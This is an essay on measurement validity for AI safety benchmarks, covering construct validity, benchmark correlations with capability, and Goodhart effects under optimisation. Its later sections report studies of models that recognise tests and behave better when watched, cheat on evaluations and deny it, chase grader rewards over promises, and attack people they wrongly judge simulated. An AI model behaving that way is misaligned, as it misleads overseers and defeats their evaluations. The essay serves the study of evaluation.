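The condition that the attribute must exist is difficult to apply to normative properties. For example, the company that defined unfair treatment as text that demeans certain groups also decided which patterns to count and chose to add the counts together, so it partly invented what it measures. If the attribute did not exist before these choices, it is hard to see how it could cause anything.

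But a convention usually settles only what a word covers. Many countries treat people as adults from 18 because legislators picked that number, yet a person's age is a fact, and it explains why a passport and a birth certificate agree. Likewise, the company's staff decided that likening women to animals counts as demeaning, but they did not decide how often the chatbot does it. The chatbot's tendency to do it exists and causes the count, so the count can be valid in Borsboom and colleagues' sense. The total of all the counts cannot be valid in the same way because, like the Apgar score, it is a sum that someone chose, and it does not cause its own parts. It is more accurate to say that the test measures several tendencies and the company then adds up the counts. This description also keeps the value judgement visible, so people can object to it.

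The existence condition matters more when a developer claims that one hidden tendency explains many responses. HarmBench's items, for instance, fitted a model with several dimensions better than a model with one. If refusing harmful requests and withholding copyrighted text are separate tendencies, there is no single tendency for the total score to measure, however reliable that score is.

Zhao would drop the condition that the attribute be real. Scientists often validate measures of things whose existence they doubt, and Kane remarked that in many testing situations "talk of Truth seems hollow". Zhao proposes to start from validation in practice and to assume a real attribute only when doing so is scientifically useful. This suits a regulator who has to act before anyone knows whether language models have such a thing as honesty. The drawback is that safety requirements are largely about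 situations nobody has tested. We have some reason to expect a tendency to show up in those situations if it is real and causes the scores, but much less if the scores only summarize past responses.

### Passing validation without defending the concept

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept Cronbach and Meehl's method in theory but complain that well-being researchers apply only its statistical half. One of their examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire. Its developers reported that a single factor explained 66% of the variance in the answers. They also found a correlation of 0.43, adequate by the field's standards, with interviewers' ratings of 53 elderly people in Illinois.

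Such correlations are easy to find, because almost everything related to well-being correlates with almost everything else. Alexandrova and Haybron imagine two measures that both correlate with money, friendship, health and work. One implies that friendship matters more than money, and the other the reverse. Both could pass as valid even if only one is right.

Something similar has happened with life evaluation and emotional well-being, the two measures that respond differently to income. Emotional well-being is more closely tied to being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers preferred life evaluation because it responds more to the circumstances policymakers care about. But if well-being consists of pleasant feelings, it may not respond much to those circumstances, and life evaluation is the worse measure. Finding more correlations would not settle which measure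 is better, because the researchers disagree about which correlations a good measure should have.

An AI refusal test that rewards needless refusals could pass in the same way. Its scores could correlate with those of older refusal tests, its items could correlate with one another, and models altered to stop them refusing could score low. This evidence would show that the test measures strictness, but not that strictness is part of a safety requirement.

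### Kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the property. The evaluator defines the full range of relevant cases and checks that the test samples from all of it. A privacy test whose prompts all ask for home addresses, for example, leaves out medical records. An evaluator can check this without running a model, but items that look suitable can still produce scores that depend on something else. One fairness test in a collection called DecodingTrust lists a person's age, education, race and sex, asks the model whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and compares the predictions across groups. Desai and colleagues found that its scores correlate more strongly with knowledge tests than with other bias tests. The correlation is negative, so models that score higher on knowledge tests tend to look less fair. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with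 more information about real inequality may predict larger gaps between groups.

Convergent evidence shows that measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant evidence shows that they agree more than measures of different constructs do. Cronbach and Meehl use the two together to set rough bounds on how much of a score reflects its construct. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. The correlation with the laboratory task gives a tentative lower bound of 0.60², or 36%, on the share that reflects creativity. That share is therefore tentatively between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

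Predictive evidence compares scores with later outcomes, such as complaints of discrimination after a chatbot's release. It comes closest to what a regulator cares about. Salaudeen and colleagues note that scores on narrow datasets tend not to predict how useful general-purpose models are in practice.

Another of Cronbach and Meehl's methods is to watch how people arrive at their answers. For AI, this means reading the responses, which can expose faults that statistics miss. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), two software frameworks for running AI agents at first differed by 48 points on a test of factual recall. The scoring code searched for a standalone capital letter, so when a model began "I can determine that", the code recorded the answer as option I. Fixing the bug cut the gap to 15 points. An elaborate check of how results varied with the method of analysis had not caught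 the error.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests use the same method. For example, skill at choosing among options raises scores on multiple-choice tests of both bias and privacy. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several properties (traits) by several methods and putting all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

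Suppose an evaluator tests many models for bias and privacy protection, measuring each property with both a multiple-choice test and open questions scored by an AI judge. Each set of scores is scaled to a variance of 1, of which a share *P* comes from the property, a share *M* from the format, and the rest from noise. If bias and privacy protection correlate at 0.2 and the two formats have unrelated effects, the correlations between the sets of scores are as follows.

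| Pair of scores | Formula | *P* = 0.5, *M* = 0.2 | *P* = 0.2, *M* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, run twice | *P* + *M* | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Same property, different format | *P* | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Different property, same format | 0.2*P* + *M* | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Different property, different format | 0.2*P* | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Campbell and Fiske's main requirement is that tests of the same property in different formats correlate clearly, and more strongly than tests of different properties, even ones that share a format. The tests with *P* = 0.5 pass, because tests that share only a property correlate at 0.50 and tests that share only a format correlate at 0.30. The tests with *P* = 0.2 fail, because a multiple-choice bias test correlates more strongly with a multiple-choice privacy test (0.54) than with an open-question bias test (0.20). The two sets are equally reliable, so an evaluator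 who only repeated the tests would not notice the difference.

AI benchmarks rarely form a complete table of this kind because their makers didn't design them together, so researchers have had to adapt the method to whatever tests exist.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

In the earliest of these studies, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety tests differ from tests of general capability. They scored 26 chat models on twelve capability tests. Their measure of general capability was the weighted combination of these scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variance. They then correlated the models' ranking on this measure with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score meant safer behaviour.

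| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions that the passage answers | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions that the passage leaves open | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like additional capability tests. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

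Sometimes a score's formula shows why it tracks something other than the intended property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often assess calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, this is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, the Brier score correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.955). Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.20).

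The correlation with capability is harder to interpret for other tests. Developers with more money may build more capable models and also do more safety training, in which case even a valid safety test would correlate with capability. An evaluator could check for this by comparing models of equal capability that had different safety training. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is valid either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because the test can be unrelated to both capability and safety.

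### Tests that share a label but not a ranking

Desai and colleagues extended this comparison from one general factor to many separate concepts. They ran 53 models on 56 tests, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each test with the concept its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They excluded four tests on which the best models scored almost the same as typical ones, and four with formatting problems. For the remaining 48, they checked whether tests with the same label ranked the models similarly.

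Desai and colleagues found that capability tests with the same label correlated positively with each other, but safety tests with the same label often did not. Correlations between pairs of tests labelled bias, refusal or safety detection were frequently close to zero or negative. The researchers also predicted hidden responses on pairs of tests, first assuming one shared ability and then a separate ability for each test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved predictions for tests with the same label by only 0.012 for capability tests, but by 0.032 for safety tests.

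Even the capability tests met only half of Campbell and Fiske's requirement. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests, so the two may not measure different abilities. Safety tests labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind.

Format explained part of the pattern. Desai and colleagues took the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and predicted how strongly each pair of tests would correlate, based on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, open questions scored by exact match, or open questions scored by an AI judge). Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. The exact ratio means little, because when they distinguished only between tests with an AI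 judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. This shift suggests that concept and format overlap in these tests, which makes their effects hard to separate.

BBQ's accuracy score, which developers often report as their only measure of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ren and colleagues' figures suggest a partial explanation. Half of BBQ's questions have an answer in the passage, so they mostly test reading. Scores on those questions rose with capability, while scores on the other half, the open questions, fell slightly. However, the two studies used different models and may have scored the open questions differently.

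Tests of over-refusal, which penalize a model for refusing harmless requests, did much better. OR-Bench agreed with other over-refusal tests far more than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, by between 0.52 and 0.62, so it is not another capability test. It is less clear whether over-refusal differs from refusal, because the strong negative correlation between them would also appear if both kinds of test measured how strict a model is.

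### Changing the scorer or the format

Two existing tests of bias usually differ in their prompts, format and scorer all at once, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effects of the prompts and the scorer by scoring the responses to each of five prompt sets with each of five scorers, for 13 open-weight models. When they changed only the scorer, so that every scorer rated identical responses, the share marked unsafe had a median standard deviation of 0.155. When they kept the scorer and changed the prompts, it was 0.099. However, the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

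The choice of test affected some models' rankings more than others. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest under every combination, and two of the three models altered to remove refusals stayed among the four least safe. This is reassuring, because a useful test of harmfulness must detect such an alteration. Models in the middle moved much more, and one that had been trained further on financial text shifted by nine places. This matters because a buyer is more likely to need help choosing among these models than spotting one that never refuses.

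Khan and Hadfield-Menell then built a version of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, with kinds of harm as the traits and the five benchmarks as the methods.

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
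| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud meets Campbell and Fiske's requirement and privacy clearly fails it. A model's rank on one benchmark's privacy prompts predicts its rank on that benchmark's other harms much better than it predicts its rank on another benchmark's privacy prompts. Only four of the ten kinds of harm met the requirement, and with 13 models none of their margins is large enough to rely on. The figure of 0.813 also means that models that help with fraud tend to help with other harms. So the fraud scores may measure a general willingness to comply, which would also make the benchmarks agree. Including models that almost never refuse probably raised all these correlations.

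The responses suggest why privacy did so badly. Some prompts are questions about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. One scorer marks any substantial explanation as unsafe, while another does so only if the response gives usable steps. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched the categories by name only, so the prompts labelled "privacy" in two benchmarks may concern different things.

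Gringras gave five models from early 2026 the same 220 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. Without the options, the share of answers that did not flatter the user's opinion rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the share of unbiased answers on BBQ rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, the share of correct answers fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Because the scores moved in different directions, no single correction could convert one format's scores into the other's. The format also changed which model was least sycophantic. In multiple choice it was GPT-5.2, with 57.1% non-flattering answers against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and on the open questions it was Opus, with 75.0% against 60.0%. Code extracted the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so the differences could come from the format, the scoring or both, but not from the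 questions.

A change of format can also happen without the tester noticing. Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, software that decides how to call the model and what to do with its answers. Gringras tested six models with three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, scoring 60,112 responses in total. Two of the scaffolds changed the overall score by less than a point. The third, which splits a task into parts and then combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. It also dropped the answer options when it split up the questions. In a follow-up with five models, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of them and none of it for Llama 4. For at least those four, much of the apparent loss of safety came from removing the options from a multiple-choice test.

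Gringras also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well differences between the models' average scores would generalize to other benchmarks and scaffolds. Only five models had complete data, and the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that the average could be useless or very good, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as finding almost no generalizability. That uncertainty alone is a reason not to base a release decision on the average.

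### Bad tests or a many-sided concept?

Tests can be good even when their results agree poorly, as Desai and colleagues point out about their own results. Safety concepts can depend on the task, the user and the standard people apply. The parts of a concept also need not correlate, just as a baby's heart rate and muscle tone need not. If one test measures whether a chatbot insults people and another measures whether it recommends men and women for jobs equally often, both may work perfectly and still rank chatbots differently on fairness.

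The reply is plausible, but it could excuse any failed test, so an evaluator needs further evidence to tell whether the test is bad or the concept has many sides.

The cheapest check is for noise. Random error lowers a correlation by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two bias tests correlate at 0.30 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation without noise would be 0.60, and longer tests might remove the disagreement. With reliabilities of 0.9, it would be only 0.33, so noise does not explain the disagreement.

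The evaluator can then divide the concept into its supposed parts and build two tests of each part, in different formats. If fairness has several parts, the two tests of insults should agree, and so should the two tests of job recommendations, even if insults and recommendations are unrelated. If the tests are bad, even two tests of the same part will disagree. Desai and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this check, with bias divided by the group it targets. The ranking of models on BBQ's gender questions was closer to their ranking on BBQ's race questions than to their ranking on DecodingTrust's gender questions. Dividing bias into "gender bias" and "racial bias" therefore does not appear to explain the disagreement, though some other division might.

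When two scorers disagree about the same responses, as they do on privacy, people can apply each scorer's written rubric by hand. If their verdicts under each rubric match that rubric's scorer, the rubrics define privacy harm differently, and someone has to choose between the definitions. If people who follow a rubric carefully disagree with its scorer, the scorer is making errors.

Changing one part of the concept in an experiment would give stronger evidence, and Borsboom and colleagues' account requires it. A developer could train a model to stop insulting people while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. If the insult test is sound, its score should improve, and the score on a test of job recommendations should stay about the same. If both scores improve, they share a cause, and if neither does, the insult test is suspect.

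Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to split a concept after a prediction fails, but only if they then test the new version on fresh data. Otherwise the parts may fit only the results that suggested them. Until that evidence exists, Cronbach and Meehl place the burden of proof on the test. Its developer may keep believing in it and revising the theory, but no one is justified in basing a final decision about a system on the score.

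## Testing whether the score survives being a target

Validation studies mostly describe systems built before anyone had a reason to raise the score. Once a regulator makes the score a condition of sale, or a developer trains on it, people start choosing and altering systems to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart saw something similar in monetary policy, and wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control things. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made the best-known version famous in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits that wording to Keith Hoskin.

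Goodhart's law is too strong if read literally. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal. Whether this happens depends on the kind of error in the proxy and how hard people optimize it.

### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separated four ways in which the link can fail.

Choosing the system with the best score on a noisy test produces a regressional effect: the winner's score tends to overstate its true performance. Suppose 50 systems all have a true attack success rate of 5%, meaning that one attempt in twenty makes them misbehave. A buyer tries 100 attacks on each and picks the system with the lowest rate. There is an 85% chance that at least one system will show a rate of 1% or less by luck alone, and the buyer will then expect that rate from a system whose true rate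 is 5%.

An extremal effect occurs when a relation that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extreme. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more harmful requests may well be safer. But a chatbot that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a drug, would have the highest possible refusal rate.

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when people raise a metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, careful chatbots tend to add warnings to medical advice, so the share of answers with a warning may indicate how careful a chatbot is. A developer can raise that share to 100% by adding the same warning to every answer, without changing the advice.

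The adversarial effect occurs only when someone with other aims knows how the score works. If an automated judge rates answers for honesty and happens to favour long ones, a developer who wants a certificate can train its model to give longer answers. Running the test more often would help the buyer in the first example, but it wouldn't fix the problem with the warnings or the long answers.

### Selecting on a flawed score

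El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study selection with a very simple model. Each candidate system has a true value on the goal, *G*, and a score, *M*, which differs from it by a discrepancy *ξ*:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

They assume at first that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If *ε*² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the goal, then the correlation between score and goal across all candidates is

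*ρ* = 1/√(1 + *ε*²)

They then keep only the top-scoring fraction, *α*, and look at the correlation within that group as *α* shrinks. If the correlation falls to about zero, there is a weak Goodhart effect, and pushing the score further is useless. If it turns negative, the effect is strong, and pushing further does harm.

A score that correlates closely with quality can still fail when selection is strict, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 systems have true qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The score equals the quality, except that a bug adds 2 points for ten systems picked at random. The correlation between score and quality across all the systems is 0.98. If a regulator approves the top 3%, the average quality of the approved systems is 0.97, compared with 0.985 under a perfect score. But if the regulator approves only the top 0.1%, it approves exactly the ten systems with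 the bug, and their expected average quality is 0.5, the same as for any ten systems picked at random.

### Why the tail matters

The bug did damage because a few errors were very large. The tail of a distribution describes how fast large values become rare. Normally distributed errors have a thin tail, so an error more than six standard deviations above the mean has a chance of about one in a billion. A power law has a thick tail. If the density is proportional to *x*^(−3.5), doubling a threshold makes errors above it only about six times rarer, however high the threshold already is.

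A system needs either very high quality or a very large error to reach an extreme score, so the more common of the two dominates among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what follows when quality lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law with exponent *β*. Among systems of quality *g* that clear a high threshold *m*, the average score is

*m* + (*m* − *g*)/(*β* − 2)

With *β* = 3.5 and a threshold of 3, the systems of quality 0 that pass the threshold score 5 points on average, and those of quality 1 score about 4.3. The worse systems need larger errors to pass, and under a power law, larger errors also tend to overshoot by more. The highest scores in the selected group therefore go mostly to the worse systems. As selection gets stricter, average quality first rises and then falls back to its level without selection.

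With exponential errors, whose tail is thinner, the expected overshoot is the same for every system. A regulator then can't use the score to distinguish quality within the top group, and average quality levels off, which is a weak effect. If quality has no upper limit and its tail is thicker than that of the errors, selection keeps improving, and the correlation between score and quality among top scorers approaches 1.

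When quality and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers falls to zero very slowly as selection gets stricter, and their average quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. For example, if the overall correlation *ρ* is 0.9, the correlation within the top 1% is 0.54, but those systems are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 2.7 if the score measured quality perfectly.

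El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective one can be. For thick tails, the limit is *ε* = √(1/*ρ*² − 1). For normal tails, it is exp(−1/(2*ε*²)).

| Correlation across all systems | Smallest safe fraction, thick tail | Smallest safe fraction, normal tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | One in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | No practical limit |

Most people who validate tests would be very pleased with a correlation of 0.9, but with thick tails it would not justify selecting even the top-scoring third of the systems. These limits are only orders of magnitude, though. In the case of the bug, *ε* is 0.22, yet average quality kept rising until the regulator was selecting only the top 3%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also plot a case where both the goal and the errors follow power laws and *ε* is 1/256. In that case, the harm begins only when selecting about the top one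 in four million.

### When the error depends on the goal

The independence assumption is often false. A system that behaves badly has more to gain from a flaw in the judge than one that behaves well, so the worst systems may have the largest errors in their scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the tail of the errors is thickest for the worst systems, selecting on the score can lower the average value of the goal without limit, even when the errors average zero at every level of quality.

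They also simulate a feedback loop in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure underestimates how fast those tastes drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The highest true score of any version was 56,539.

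Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption in two settings. In the first, the goal and error are jointly normal, and the effect stays benign whatever their correlation, provided the goal varies more than the error. In the second, the goal is exponentially distributed, and the errors follow a power law and tend to be larger when the goal is smaller. As the threshold *m* rises, the average goal among the selected systems shrinks towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where a larger *b* means a thinner error tail. Doubling a high threshold divides the average goal by four when *b* = 3 and by eight when *b* = 4. A thinner tail therefore makes the outcome worse in this setting, the reverse of the independent case. They prove this for only one form of dependence, so it doesn't show that thin tails are dangerous in general. But an evaluator who knows the shape of the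 error distribution and not which systems the errors favour cannot predict the outcome.

### What a validation study misses

An evaluator who validated the buggy score on 50 systems would have a 95% chance of picking none of the ten faulty ones. If that happened, the evaluator would report a perfect correlation. Most of the studies of AI tests described so far covered between 13 and 192 models, so they could easily miss an error that affects one system in a thousand.

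A larger sample would solve this problem for a regulator who only selects among existing systems. It would not be enough for a developer who trains on the score, because training produces systems outside the sampled population. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that correlation alone should not count as a strong argument that maximizing a measure is safe. The useful evidence is a correlation among systems already selected or trained on the metric.

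### Training against a reward model

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its predictions are a proxy for those preferences, and training strongly optimizes the language model to score well on them. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of this optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), still the standard experiment on the subject.

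Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy by two methods. In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Reinforcement learning trains the model itself to write answers that the proxy scores highly.

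As optimization went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose for a time and then fell. To track the amount of optimization, the researchers used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-*n*, the gain in the true score fitted

*d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-*n* the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so if the true score peaks at 100 answers, all of the gain is gone only at about 5 million. Best-of-*n* is therefore a gentle method. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), and the model moved much further from where it started. Larger proxies and more labelled data put off the decline.

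The experiment shows only how far a small reward model's scores can diverge from a large one's. People might also disagree with the large model, in which case the real peak would come earlier.

A common safeguard penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that the penalty may not work. If the proxy's scores have a thick tail, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high proxy score, a small penalty and a low true reward.

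In 2022, researchers could treat the optimized model as passive, pushed towards high scores by training. More recently, researchers have tested whether the model itself has learned to aim at the score, and whether it acts differently when it thinks it is being scored.

### Systems that recognize a test

Language models are now good at telling tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own earlier work, each in a fresh session. Across six groups of standard tests, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of the records from real use. Exam-style questions and similar cues made most of the tests recognisable.

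The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings.

It does no harm for a model to notice a test if it behaves as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic's audit used tools that read a model's internal activity, and it linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by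 how much.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and misbehaves in 2% of those, but in 12% of the rest. The measured rate is 3%. If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, its rate there will be 11.5%. To measure the effect of suspicion, an evaluator needs an experiment that changes only the model's belief about whether it is being tested. Comparing the two groups of runs isn't enough, because the runs that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways.

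Two recent experiments of this kind seem to disagree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the start of a task that invites cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative.

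*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the evaluation's objective shifted them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, because peralice's line mentioned behaviour and so revealed the objective as well as the fact of the test.

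Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. So tests can overstate a danger as well as hide one, and an evaluator can't correct for awareness by always assuming real behavior is worse than the score suggests.

It is still risky to dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought the situation was simulated. During one of AISI's tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They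 recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, regardless of whether the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

### Systems that aim at the grader

Some models raise their scores by exploiting the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a model can complete a difficult task without having the ability the task was meant to reveal. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

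Reward-seeking is a more general tendency of a model to do whatever it believes the grader (the automated process that scores its output) rewards. It is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. Both copies then face a task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by using it. An honest model would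 keep its promise in either case, so the difference between the copies indicates how far behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
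|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They also tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the user and one the developer. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of four tasks it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They also applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. That version's average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

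Anyone who saw only that column would take the late version's 9% for a good honesty score. If the tendency is common, high scores no longer distinguish honest models from models that expect their honesty to be checked. Evaluation awareness means the score holds only under observation, and reward-seeking means it also depends on the model still believing in deployment that honesty is what earns reward. Repeating the test can't confirm that it will. The evidence comes mostly from coding tasks and from versions of one old model that OpenAI had not finished training, so we can infer little from it about how common reward-seeking is in released products.

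### Is distortion inevitable?

Nearly every safety metric differs from its goal somewhere, but targeting the metric doesn't necessarily spoil it. The result depends on how much optimization it takes to find the difference and how much the goal improves in the meantime. In the normal case above, the goal never stops improving. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, optimizing the proxy helped until the peak, and a developer who stopped there would have been better off than one who had refused to use a proxy.

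For years, researchers competed to raise their models' scores on ImageNet, a photo-labelling test, using the same test photos. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new set of photos by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos, but those that did better on the old photos also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. The competition had therefore made models better at labelling photos of this kind. Because the new test copied the old method, we cannot tell from this result whether ImageNet measures vision in any wider sense.

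Evidence about safety metrics is thinner. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model that, during internal use, took unwanted actions the company's tests had missed. The company suspended access and built new tests from those incidents. It reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, contrary to the argument from inevitability. But it gives no figures, and it added monitoring and other training at about the same time, so it is uncertain how much the tests contributed. If they did help, this may be because the test items came from real work and the easiest way to pass them was to behave better.

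A developer who wants to target a metric should therefore expect some distortion, and needs a way to notice when it outweighs the benefit.

### Checking a metric while people optimize it

The evaluator should begin by estimating the pressure on the metric. If a developer scores 200 versions of a system and releases the best, it is selecting the top 0.5%, which is far stricter than the 48% limit for a metric with a correlation of 0.9 and thick-tailed errors. If the developer trains on the score, or on a judge similar to the one behind it, the pressure is greater and can't be measured by a simple count. The evaluator can ask the developer for the number of versions it tested and the data and judges it used in training, and ask what it stands to gain from a pass.

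Next, the evaluator should keep some test items secret, along with at least one whole instrument that has its own format and judge. The invented scores below show why both are necessary.

| | Public items | Secret items, same instrument | Secret instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| After memorizing the items | 95 | 81 | 71 |
| After learning to please the judge | 95 | 94 | 71 |
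| After real improvement | 95 | 94 | 84 |

Secret items expose memorization, but they can't distinguish the third row from the fourth. The secret instrument can, if it doesn't have the same gaps as the first. An assistant can lower its lie rate by evading questions, a company can publish documents only to raise its score on a transparency index, and a defence can stop only the attacks in the test. A second instrument with the same gap would confirm each of these false gains. A developer who adjusts the system ten times in response to the secret results has selected on them too, so the evaluator should limit how often anyone may see them.

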